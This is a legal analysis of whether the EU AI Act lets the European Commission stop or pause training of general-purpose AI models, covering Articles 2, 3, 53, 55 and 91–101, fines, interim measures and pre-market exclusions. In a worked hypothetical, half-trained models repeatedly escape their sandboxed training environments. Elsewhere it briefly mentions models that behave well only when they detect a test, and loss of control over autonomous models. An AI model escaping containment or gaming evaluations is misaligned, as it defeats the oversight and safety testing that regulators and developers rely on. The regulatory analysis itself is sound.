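# Whether the EU AI Act's enforcement powers can reach model training

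## What the AI Act regulates and what training a model involves

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets conditions on others, and places separate duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models. These are large models, such as OpenAI's GPT series or Google's Gemini, that can do many different jobs. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive body, may enforce the duties on these model builders, which it does through a department called the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate these companies, ask them to reduce a model's risks or take it off the market, and fine them if they refuse.

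No court has ruled on whether the Commission can make a laboratory stop training a model that the Commission considers dangerous, and the Act's text supports arguments either way. The Act follows the pattern of EU product law, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that happen before a product reaches the market. But Article 55 requires the companies behind the most capable models to mitigate risks that stem from developing them. The answer probably differs between a model already on the market and one the laboratory never releases, and it also depends on what "training" means.

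### The stages of training

A general-purpose model is a file of billions of numbers called weights, and training adjusts those numbers until the model does something useful. Laboratories first test their methods in small experimental runs. They then commit a large cluster of chips, often for months, to one large pre-training run, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission reads the Act, describe this as the foundational run, which builds the model's general capabilities.

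During post-training, the next stage, engineers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to favour whatever earned high grades. Much of these models' recent skill at long programming jobs comes from post-training.

Engineers test unfinished versions of a model during training, and staff may start using it then, well before any customer does. Training can also continue after release, when a company post-trains a model it already sells and ships the result as an update.

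A halt on training would interrupt pre-training or post-training, the stages at which the weights change. A laboratory that stops halfway through pre-training has spent a great deal of money on a model it probably cannot sell. One that stops during reinforcement learning in post-training still has a working model, which it can test, use internally and perhaps release. In both cases the laboratory keeps the weights and could resume the run the next day. Withdrawing a model from the market cuts off customers but allows training to continue.

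### A law about products

EU product safety law barely regulates a toy prototype while it stays in the maker's workshop, even if it is full of small parts that could choke a child. The maker takes on legal duties when it puts the toy on the EU market. From then on, the authorities can inspect the toy, have it withdrawn from shops or have it recalled from people's homes.

Product rules can prescribe how a product is made. The AI Act does this for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, whose developers must use training data of a certain quality. But the Act still enforces this requirement by restricting access to the market. A developer who used bad data is barred from selling the system, which is different from an official ordering the training run to stop.

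Lawmakers kept to this pattern when they amended the Act in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a ban, from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. For providers, the ban covers only placing such a system on the market or putting it into service, and the preamble expressly leaves them free to develop the underlying technical capabilities. This is decent evidence of how the legislature thinks about development in general, but weaker evidence about the largest models, because Article 55 explicitly mentions their development.

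Four definitions in Article 3 fix where the market begins:

- **Placing on the market** (Article 3(9)) means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the EU for the first time.
- **Making available on the market** (Article 3(10)) is supplying the system or model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free.
- **Putting into service** (Article 3(11)) is supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer, meaning whoever uses it professionally, or for the provider's own use, in the EU. The definition covers systems and does not mention models.
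- **General-purpose AI model** (Article 3(63)) is a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into a variety of other systems or applications. The definition excepts models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

The exception at the end of Article 3(63) puts the market boundary inside the definition itself, in addition to the exclusion in Article 2(8). The European Commission's page of questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, quotes the definition but leaves out this exception.

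A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. On a literal reading, a company that has never supplied a model in the EU is not yet a provider of one. The definition applies wherever the company is based. According to the European Commission's Guidelines, a model can reach the market as a download, as a physical copy or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model running on the provider's own computers. A Californian laboratory that sells API access to a developer in Paris has therefore placed its model on the EU market, even if all the chips used to train it are in Texas.

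### Models and systems

An AI model, such as one of the GPT models, is the trained part of an AI system. A system, such as ChatGPT, adds an interface and other software so that people can use the model. The Act's rules for systems depend on what the system is for, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts them into four levels of risk, from banned practices down to uses with little or no risk. The rules for general-purpose models depend on the model's capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, and they apply however the model is used.

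The distinction between systems and models also affects enforcement. The 2026 amendment put the AI Office in sole charge of most systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also built the underlying model. The European Parliament and Council gave the office strong powers over those systems, including powers to enter business premises in the EU, seal rooms and records during an inspection, and impose periodic penalty payments. A company's own chatbot would normally fall under these powers, but the model underneath it does not, at least as a model. A training run produces a model, so anyone who wants to stop a run has to rely mainly on the older, more limited powers over models in Articles 91 to 93.

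### Which models count as posing systemic risk

Most of the argument about training concerns general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models and can spread at scale. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission gives two examples: a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, and unintended loss of control over a model that acts autonomously.

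A model can enter the class in two ways. It belongs automatically if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). That threshold is a hundred times the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The Commission has said that training a model at the 10^25 threshold costs tens of millions of euros, citing a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria such as evaluation results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

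The threshold counts cumulative computation, so a model can cross it in the middle of a training run. A laboratory that plans to use 10^26 operations at a steady rate over a hundred days would pass 10^25 on day ten. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. Since companies allocate their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts and to notify it based on that estimate. On the Commission's reading, it should therefore learn of a large new model at roughly the time the run begins, long before the provider has a model to sell.

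A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. In the Commission's view, a dangerous model with good safeguards still counts as a model with systemic risk, and the safeguards go towards meeting the provider's duties. If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, the provider must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment.

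### The duties

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation, including on training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems the information they need to understand its capabilities and limits;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

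Providers of genuinely open-source models escape the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds that the provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether these stem from the development, the placing on the market or the use of the model;
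- track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these is a duty to stop training. The duty to mitigate systemic risks comes closest, because stopping a run is one way to mitigate a risk that the run creates. Whether the Commission may require a provider to stop a run when the provider would prefer another measure, such as tighter security or a restricted release, is a separate question.

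### When a model is still the same model

Product law works well for goods that are finished when they leave the factory, but a model can be trained further after release. Someone then has to decide whether a model that has had another three months of reinforcement learning is the old product or a new one. The Act's preamble refers to measures along the model's entire "lifecycle" without defining the word. In its Guidelines, the European Commission considers the lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run" and to continue while the model is available on the market and in use. Under the Guidelines, any further work on the model by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, belongs to that same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

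The Commission concludes that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risk under Article 55 continuously throughout the lifecycle, with fuller exercises at regular intervals and before key decisions. The duty therefore begins when the large pre-training run starts and does not cover small experimental runs before it.

Under the definition, further post-training of a model already on sale is part of the lifecycle of a product that the Act plainly covers. A new large pre-training run begins a new model with its own lifecycle, and that model has not yet reached any market. The strength of the Commission's legal position could therefore depend on whether a laboratory improves its old base model or starts again, a choice it will usually make for engineering reasons. The Commission says that distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and the merging of weights make it hard to say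 where one model ends, so it reads "model" broadly. A different company that modifies a model becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

All of this is the Commission's interpretation, and its Guidelines are not binding. The Commission acknowledges in them that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it has also said it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines, so they matter a good deal for providers' near-term decisions. A court might still find the definition too broad, particularly for the months before release, where it fits poorly with Article 2(8).

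### Dates, and what the 2026 amendment left alone

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in steps. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The chapter on penalties took effect on the same day, but the European Parliament briefing records that this excluded Article 101, which allows the Commission to fine these providers. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

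The amending Regulation 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the enforcement powers took effect. Most of its 43 amendments to the Act concern AI systems, and its best-known effect is to postpone the rules for high-risk ones. It changed little in the articles that matter for training. Article 2 has new wording on certain regulated products and on data protection. Article 3 has a revised definition of "safety component" and new definitions for small and mid-sized companies. A change to Article 56(6) removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act. The European Parliament and Council did not change the exclusion in Article 2(8), the definitions of placing on the market and of a general-purpose AI model, the duties in Articles 53 and 55, the Commission's powers over models in Articles 88 to 94, or the fines in Article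 101. The tension between Article 2(8) and Article 55 therefore remains as it was in 2024, although lawmakers had the Act open for amendment less than a month before enforcement began.

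## A model already sold in the EU: the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93

Suppose a company has sold a general-purpose model with systemic risk to European customers since the autumn of 2025, and the Commission starts to worry about the model. The Act almost certainly applies. The company is a provider, its model is on the market, and it owes all the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It is unclear how much the Commission can make the company do, and whether the Commission's powers extend to the computers on which the company is still training the model.

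### Requests for information

The Commission will usually begin with "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes these as its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough. The Act also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to open a "structured dialogue" before it requests information or access to a model, and before the Commission requests a measure.

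The Commission can send a formal request for information without suspecting a breach. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 oblige the provider to keep, plus any additional information needed to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply what the Commission asks for.

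The power to request information reaches training quite easily, because the provider's duties extend to how it develops the model. The Commission can ask which training runs are under way on a marketed model, what tasks the reinforcement learning uses and what has gone wrong so far. It receives only information, and the run continues in the meantime.

The Commission first used the power in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while a legal briefing on Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is very likely right, because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, which puts him close to the companies that received the requests, and because 29 August was a Saturday. The later date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about enforcement by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission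 vice-president in charge of digital policy. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that she posted it that weekend and that the Commission confirmed the requests on Tuesday 1 September.

According to Mondaq, the Commission sent two sets of requests. The first, on safety and security, asked how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, whether independent outsiders evaluate the models, and how providers monitor them once they are on the market. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. It asked for those summaries and an explanation of how the companies comply with EU copyright law. Boursorama's report seems to give "more than 30" as the combined total for both sets, so the exact split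 is uncertain. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that they included Chinese companies, that the Commission was still reviewing the replies, and that the requests did not mean it had found a breach. By then the Commission had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic separate questions about security incidents. Nothing in these accounts suggests that it asked anyone to stop or change a training run.

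Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which raises the question of whether the companies had to reply. For AI systems, the 2026 amendment distinguishes simple requests from requests made by formal decision. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* page, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be correct. If the AI Office asks by formal decision, the company also risks a fine for an incomplete answer. Article 91, which covers models, makes no such distinction, and Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply with a request. A company that ignored a "simple" request about its model would therefore risk a fine, though it could argue that the Commission had chosen a label that elsewhere in the Act means answering is voluntary.

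Requests for information only help if the Commission knows what to ask about, and outsiders can rarely see a training run. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, along with complaint channels for the public and for companies that build on other companies' models. Whistleblowers are likely to be the most useful of these sources on training.

### Evaluating the model

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model after consulting the Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for doing so. The office may evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In this second case, it does not need to request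 information first.

The Act mentions access through APIs and source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the detailed procedure and has been in force since 10 August 2026, lets the Commission ask for much more, including the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have, set minimum connection speeds, and require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators tried.

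The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must check an expert's links to the provider and its competitors over at least the previous 12 months, but it can appoint members of the scientific panel without a call for applications.

It is less clear which version of the model the Commission can test. Article 92 covers "the general-purpose AI model concerned". Under the Guidelines' lifecycle reading, that includes the half-trained version on the company's servers. A provider that rejects the Guidelines would offer only the version on sale. The Commission could fine the provider for refusing access, and a court would then have to decide what "the model" means.

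The Commission also needs staff to evaluate models. Just before the powers took effect, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff. At about the same time, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, which cites the Associated Press. It is unclear how many of them joined the evaluation unit. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

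The European Parliament and Council also acknowledged the problem in the preamble to their 2026 amendment. They asked the Commission to give the office enough money, equipment and permanent expert staff to enforce the Act within reasonable timeframes, but the preamble does not create a budget for this. The Commission is meanwhile building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the technology news site Heise.

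A shortage of evaluators also limits what the Commission can legally do, because it must evaluate a model before it can request that the provider mitigate a systemic risk.

### What the Commission can request

Article 93 contains the powers that could change what a provider does. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to:

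- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54 (Article 54 makes providers from outside the EU appoint a representative inside it);
- implement mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restrict the making available of the model on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item does not include Article 55, so the Commission cannot simply ask a provider to comply with its duty to mitigate systemic risk. It has to use the second item, which requires an evaluation. It could instead fine the provider for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation, but a fine punishes past conduct and does not in itself require the provider to take any particular step.

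The Act does not define "serious and substantiated concern". A concern is less than proof, so the Commission probably does not have to show that the model will cause harm, or even that the provider broke a rule. "Substantiated" suggests that the Commission needs evidence it could put before a judge. The concern must also arise from the Commission's own evaluation. If an American institute published alarming test results, or the provider warned that its model was dangerous, the Commission would have an excellent reason to start an evaluation, but it would still have to carry one out.

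Oddly, the third item has no such condition. Read literally, the Act requires the Commission to test a model before asking a company to add a better filter, but not before asking it to withdraw the model from the EU. A court would probably close much of this gap by relying on the words "necessary and appropriate" and on proportionality, the general principle that an EU measure may not go further than its purpose requires. Christoph describes market restrictions as the most extreme of the requests, and the Commission describes them similarly.

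Withdrawal and recall would not stop training. Article 3 defines both terms for AI systems only. Article 3(16) defines recall as any measure aimed at returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use once deployers have it. Article 3(17) defines withdrawal as any measure aimed at preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Article 93 applies both terms to models without redefining them, and a court would presumably carry the meanings over. The provider of a model behind an API would switch off access for customers in the EU. Recall is nearly impossible for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the provider cannot retrieve or disable the copies.

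Both definitions presuppose that someone has supplied the product or is about to. A company could withdraw its model from all 27 member states, continue its training run, and sell the result in the United States. Commission officials also talk mostly about the market. In cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen argues that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, but she does not say the company should stop building it.

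Withdrawal might even weaken the Commission's power over training. After leaving the EU market, the company could argue that the model's lifecycle under the Guidelines has ended and that it is now training a model the Act no longer covers. The Commission would reply that the company did place the model on the market and that nothing in the Act undoes this. Both arguments seem reasonable.

### Whether "mitigation" can include a halt

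That leaves "mitigation measures", which the Act does not define. Suppose that in October 2026 the company starts three months of reinforcement learning on its marketed model to make it better at long computer-security tasks. European customers continue to use the old version. During the run, unfinished versions of the model repeatedly find ways out of the closed environments in which they train. The AI Office evaluates the model, including an unfinished version, and the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern.

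The Commission would meet few objections if it asked for stronger isolation of the training environment, closer monitoring, or a mandatory review of each unfinished version of the model before staff use it. A request to stop the training run until an outside expert has checked the isolation would be more difficult.

Several features of the text favour the Commission. Article 55 obliges the provider to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from development, and it would be strange if "mitigation" in Article 93 were narrower than the duty it helps to enforce. Article 93 lists market restrictions separately, so its item on mitigation must cover something else, most obviously what happens inside the company. Article 92(7) supports this reading because it provides for a dialogue about internal testing, safeguards and other internal measures that the provider has taken to mitigate systemic risks.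 Article 2(8), the usual obstacle, is also less of an obstacle here because it excludes development *before* a model is placed on the market, and this model has been on sale for a year.

The company's lawyers would start from the same list of measures. Article 93 names each of the harshest steps, and all of them concern the market. Stopping a training run can cost a company more than losing some of its customers for a month, so one would expect the list to include it if the legislature had wanted to allow it. The lawyers would add that mitigating a risk means making an activity safer while it continues, not ending it.

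Their argument from legal certainty is probably stronger. The Commission can fine a provider for refusing a requested measure, and EU courts expect the legal basis for a penalty to be clear enough for a company to know in advance what the law requires. The phrase "mitigation measures" gives a company little warning that it may have to shut down a cluster of chips.

They would also dispute that the model is on the market in the relevant sense, since customers have only ever had the old weights. A judge who found the Commission's lifecycle definition too broad could treat the new version as a product in development, which Article 2(8) protects.

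The argument about the word "mitigate" is the weakest of these. People often mitigate a risk, in the ordinary sense of the word, by stopping something for a while, as when a factory shuts down a line until a guard is back on the machine. The word fits an indefinite ban on further training much less well.

Whether the Commission could justify stopping training depends largely on where the danger comes from. In the example, the training run itself is dangerous because the model escapes during it. Keeping the finished version off the market would not prevent that, and if stronger isolation has already failed, a pause may be the mildest measure that works. If instead the training environment is secure and the Commission only fears that criminals will misuse the finished version, the company can mitigate the risk by not releasing that version or by releasing it only to vetted customers. A halt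 would then go further than necessary, and the Commission would probably lose.

A court might well accept a pause on training a model already on the market if the training causes the risk, milder measures have failed, and the pause is short with a clear condition for restarting. An open-ended halt looks much harder to defend. These predictions are fairly speculative.

A successor model is a harder case for the Commission. Suppose the company leaves the old version unchanged and plans to sell the result of a new training run under a new name and at a higher price. Under the Guidelines, the two versions are one model if they come from the same pre-training run, whatever their names. But a judge may find it artificial to treat products with different names, prices and abilities as the same model. The Commission would also need evidence about the new version. If it has tested only the old one,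 it would have to show why the same risk arises in the new run. If the successor comes from a new pre-training run, the old model's presence on the market no longer helps the Commission.

The AI Office also has to consult the Board, obtain access, run its tests and give the company a chance to respond. The Act sets no deadline for any of these steps, and a three-month training run could easily finish before they do.

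### Commitments

The Commission and the provider may never need to settle what "mitigation" means. Under Article 93(3), a provider of a model with systemic risk can use a structured dialogue with the Commission to offer commitments to mitigate the risk. The Commission may then make the commitments binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies regularly end investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

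A promise to pause a training run would fit this procedure well. Because the provider volunteers the pause, the Commission does not have to prove that it could have demanded one, and on the wording of Article 93(3) it does not need to have completed an evaluation. The provider gets certainty, and perhaps continued access to the EU market. In practice the Commission can bargain, because it can mention in the same conversation that it is considering asking for the model's withdrawal. If an EU procedure ever leads a large laboratory to pause training, this seems the most likely one.

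The consequences are less clear if the provider breaks its commitment. Under its implementing regulation, the European Commission may reopen closed proceedings. For AI systems, the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75c* page expressly allows a fine for breaking a binding commitment. For models, the list of grounds for fines in Article 101 does not mention commitments. To impose a fine, the Commission would have to argue that breaking a commitment infringes "the relevant provisions" of the Act, or that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure.

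### What a refusal costs

The Commission's page for providers describes a power of "requiring" risk mitigation measures, but Article 93 uses the verb "request". The difference is partly one of wording, since the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. For AI systems, by contrast, Article 75c requires the AI Office to *order* a company to take the necessary measures. Nothing in Articles 91 to 93 allows officials to enter a data centre, seal the servers or turn off the chips, so if a company refuses to stop a training run, the run goes on and the Commission starts proceedings for a fine.

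Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the calculation is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, which will be easy to show if the provider refused a written request. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and any commitments the provider made, including those in a code of practice.

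Article 101 has one ceiling, which applies equally to breaching the Act's rules, ignoring a request for information, denying access and refusing a requested measure. Christoph wrongly gives a lower ceiling of 1% for providers that ignore a request for information or deny access for an evaluation. Some press reports give a much higher maximum, €35 million or 7% of turnover, which applies to the AI practices that Article 5 bans outright, such as social scoring, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) gives it as the top fine under the Act in a story about two model providers. Using that figure for the company above would wrongly raise its maximum fine from €600 million to €1.4 billion.

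A €600 million fine is many times the tens of millions of euros it costs to train a model at the 10^25 threshold, but a company that expects to fall months behind a competitor if it pauses could reasonably decide to pay it. The company would also be betting that the Commission would lose in court, which is plausible given how the Act's text on mitigation is written.

### Urgent measures and daily penalties

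The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, gives the Commission two tools against companies that delay. Article 70 of that law lets it order interim measures against the largest platforms in urgent cases, on a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach appears likely at first sight. Article 76 lets it impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a platform's average daily income or turnover for each day the platform refuses to comply. The maximum fine, 6% of turnover, is also higher than under the AI Act.

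The AI Act's provisions on models contain no power to order interim measures, but the Commission has put one into its implementing regulation. Article 5(3) of that regulation allows the Commission to "order" interim measures against a model provider before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission can do this only if the case is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a *prima facie* finding of an infringement. The article does not require an evaluation. Its one example of an interim measure is preventing a model from being made available on the market, but the example is introduced by "including", so the clause could in principle also cover a temporary halt to training.

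On paper, the Commission's fastest and widest power over a marketed model is the power to order interim measures, which comes from a regulation the Commission wrote itself. The regulation cites Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act as its legal basis. Article 92(6) lets the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6) lets it set arrangements and procedural safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither mentions interim measures. An implementing act may fill in the details of a law but may not add to its essential elements, and an emergency order that keeps a product off the EU market looks like more than a detail. In the Digital Services Act, the Parliament and the Council wrote the power to order interim measures into the law.

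The Commission could reply by citing *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases, although the regulation then in force did not mention them, because its final decisions might otherwise come too late to be useful. The Court also required such measures to stay within what the Commission could order in its final decision. The judgment would therefore help the Commission defend an interim order to keep a model off the market, since Article 93 already allows it to request that. It would help much less with an order to stop training, because the Commission's underlying power to require that is disputed. Interim measures would also be weak in practice, because Article 101 does not list disobeying one among the grounds for a fine.

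No provision gives the Commission the power to impose periodic penalties on model providers, although Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules for setting the amount, and the implementing regulation contains time limits for imposing and collecting such payments. These references look like leftovers from a draft or from another law. The daily penalties for AI systems in Article 75c have the same 5% limit as those in the Digital Services Act.

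A company with an annual turnover of €20 billion takes in about €55 million a day, and 5% of that is roughly €2.7 million. If the limit is based on daily turnover, refusing to comply throughout a 90-day training run would cost the company up to about €247 million under rules like those for systems, on top of any fine. Under the rules for models, the extra days cost nothing directly, although the Commission may consider how long the refusal lasted when it sets the fine.

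### The provider's defences

Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights that companies have under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* sets out. An authority must give its exact reasons for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. The authority must normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond before it takes the measure, but in urgent cases it may act first and hear the company afterwards.

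Fines involve a longer procedure. The Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written answer of no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can see the documents behind the findings, with business secrets redacted, while a limited group of outside lawyers and experts can usually see the full file. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts the five-year period, up to ten years in total, and time while a case is before the EU courts does not count.

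The Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over the fines. It can cancel, reduce or increase them, so a company that appeals could in theory pay more. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, would hear the case first.

A provider that does not want to wait for a fine can normally challenge a Commission act in court if the act has binding legal effects. The Commission might argue that a "request" has none, but it enforces these requests with fines of up to 3% of turnover, so a court would probably hear the case. The challenge would not automatically suspend the request. A company asked to stop its training run would also have to ask the President of the General Court for a suspension, and show that complying while the case was pending would cause serious and irreparable harm. The EU courts seldom accept financial loss as irreparable, because a company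 can usually claim damages later. The company would need to argue that losing several months to its competitors is more than a financial loss.

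## A model still being trained for release in the EU

Suppose the company now starts a new model from scratch. Its large pre-training run begins in October 2026. The company expects the run to pass 10^25 operations within weeks and plans to sell the model in the EU the following spring. Nobody outside the company has used the model. The Commission learns that something is going badly wrong in the run and wants the company to stop it.

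Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has any powers over a model at this stage. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, who sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He says the difficulty arises because the Act is product legislation.

Most likely, the company already has duties for the model, but the Commission cannot enforce them until the model reaches the market. If so, the Commission could not lawfully stop the training run. There are decent arguments that the Commission has more power than this, and that the company has fewer duties.

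### The provisions that protect the company

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". The company has not placed this model on any market. It may well sell older models, and the Commission could argue that this already makes it a provider. But Articles 53 and 55 impose duties for particular models, so selling an older model does not obviously make the company the provider of one it is still training.

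Article 2(8) excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity regarding AI systems or AI models" before they reach the market or enter service. In ordinary usage, training a model is part of developing it. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) divides the work before deployment into planning and experiments, pre-training, and post-training, and finds it unclear whether the exclusion covers all three stages or only some.

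A court could therefore decide that only the early experiments count as excluded "development". That would weaken the Commission's main argument for reaching training, which relies on the same word in Article 55(1)(b). If a pre-training run is not "development" under Article 2(8), it is hard to see why it should be under Article 55.

The preamble also supports a broad exclusion. Recital 25, in the text the Council of the EU published when the Act was adopted, separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, testing and development, and leaves both outside the Act until a product reaches the market or enters service. A commercial laboratory training its next flagship model is clearly doing product-oriented work.

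The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) also excludes models "used for" research, development or prototyping before release. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) describes this repetition as puzzling. Articles 51 to 55 impose duties for general-purpose AI models, and Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission powers over them. If an unfinished model does not meet the definition, the company has no such duties for that model, and the Commission cannot use those powers to evaluate it.

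The Commission has a fairly good reply on Article 3(63). A company with a half-trained flagship model is still developing it, rather than using it *for* development. The exception could cover only the small experimental models that engineers build to test an idea and then throw away. Recital 97 supports this reading because it describes the excluded models as those used before release for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping, and a company that trains a flagship model also wants to sell it. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) calls the exceptions for models vague, so a court would have room to adopt the narrower reading. But the argument does not overcome Article 2(8), which covers any development activity "regarding" a model.

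Under Recital 97, the duties of model providers "should apply once the general-purpose AI models are placed on the market", which weakens the Commission's case. A later sentence provides that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The Commission might rely on that word, which read alone could include the months before release, but it probably means "however the company uses the model" and has little to do with when the duties start. The sentence follows an exemption for models that a company uses only in its own internal processes, and the Commission's own questions and answers treat it as a limit on that exemption.

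The recitals alone cannot settle the dispute. Pistillo cites a line of judgments under which a recital may help to explain a provision but may not depart from it. Recital 97 therefore cannot remove a duty imposed by Article 55, nor can a recital about the model's lifecycle give the Commission a power it lacks under the articles.

### The provisions that favour the Commission

Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use. Listing development separately from placing on the market suggests that the legislature wanted providers to consider the earlier stage.

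However, "stem from" describes where a risk comes from, not when the provider must act. Training might teach a model to behave well only when it detects a test. The resulting risk stems from development even if the model first harms someone a year after release. The company can therefore accept that it must address risks from development but still argue that the duty does not begin before release.

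Article 52(1) is more difficult for the company, because the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can run out in the middle of training. According to Recital 112, providers can know before training ends that a model will pass the compute threshold, and the European Commission infers that the AI Office's discussions with them should start early in development. If a company must notify the Commission during a training run, at least one of the Act's duties applies before release, so Article 2(8) cannot exclude all development before release from the Act, as it appears to.

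Recital 112 also limits how much the Commission can rely on this duty. One reason it gives for early notification is to help the AI Office anticipate the model's arrival on the market. The office can prepare its tests and get to know the company without yet having any power to intervene.

Under Recital 114, providers should evaluate their models, "in particular" before first placing them on the market, and take appropriate measures along the entire lifecycle. The duty to evaluate must therefore begin before release. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* traces the Commission's broad definition of the lifecycle to Recital 114 and to Recital 115, which deals with cybersecurity and mentions theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases. These risks are good reasons for a duty that starts early, since model weights stolen shortly before launch are just as dangerous as those stolen afterwards.
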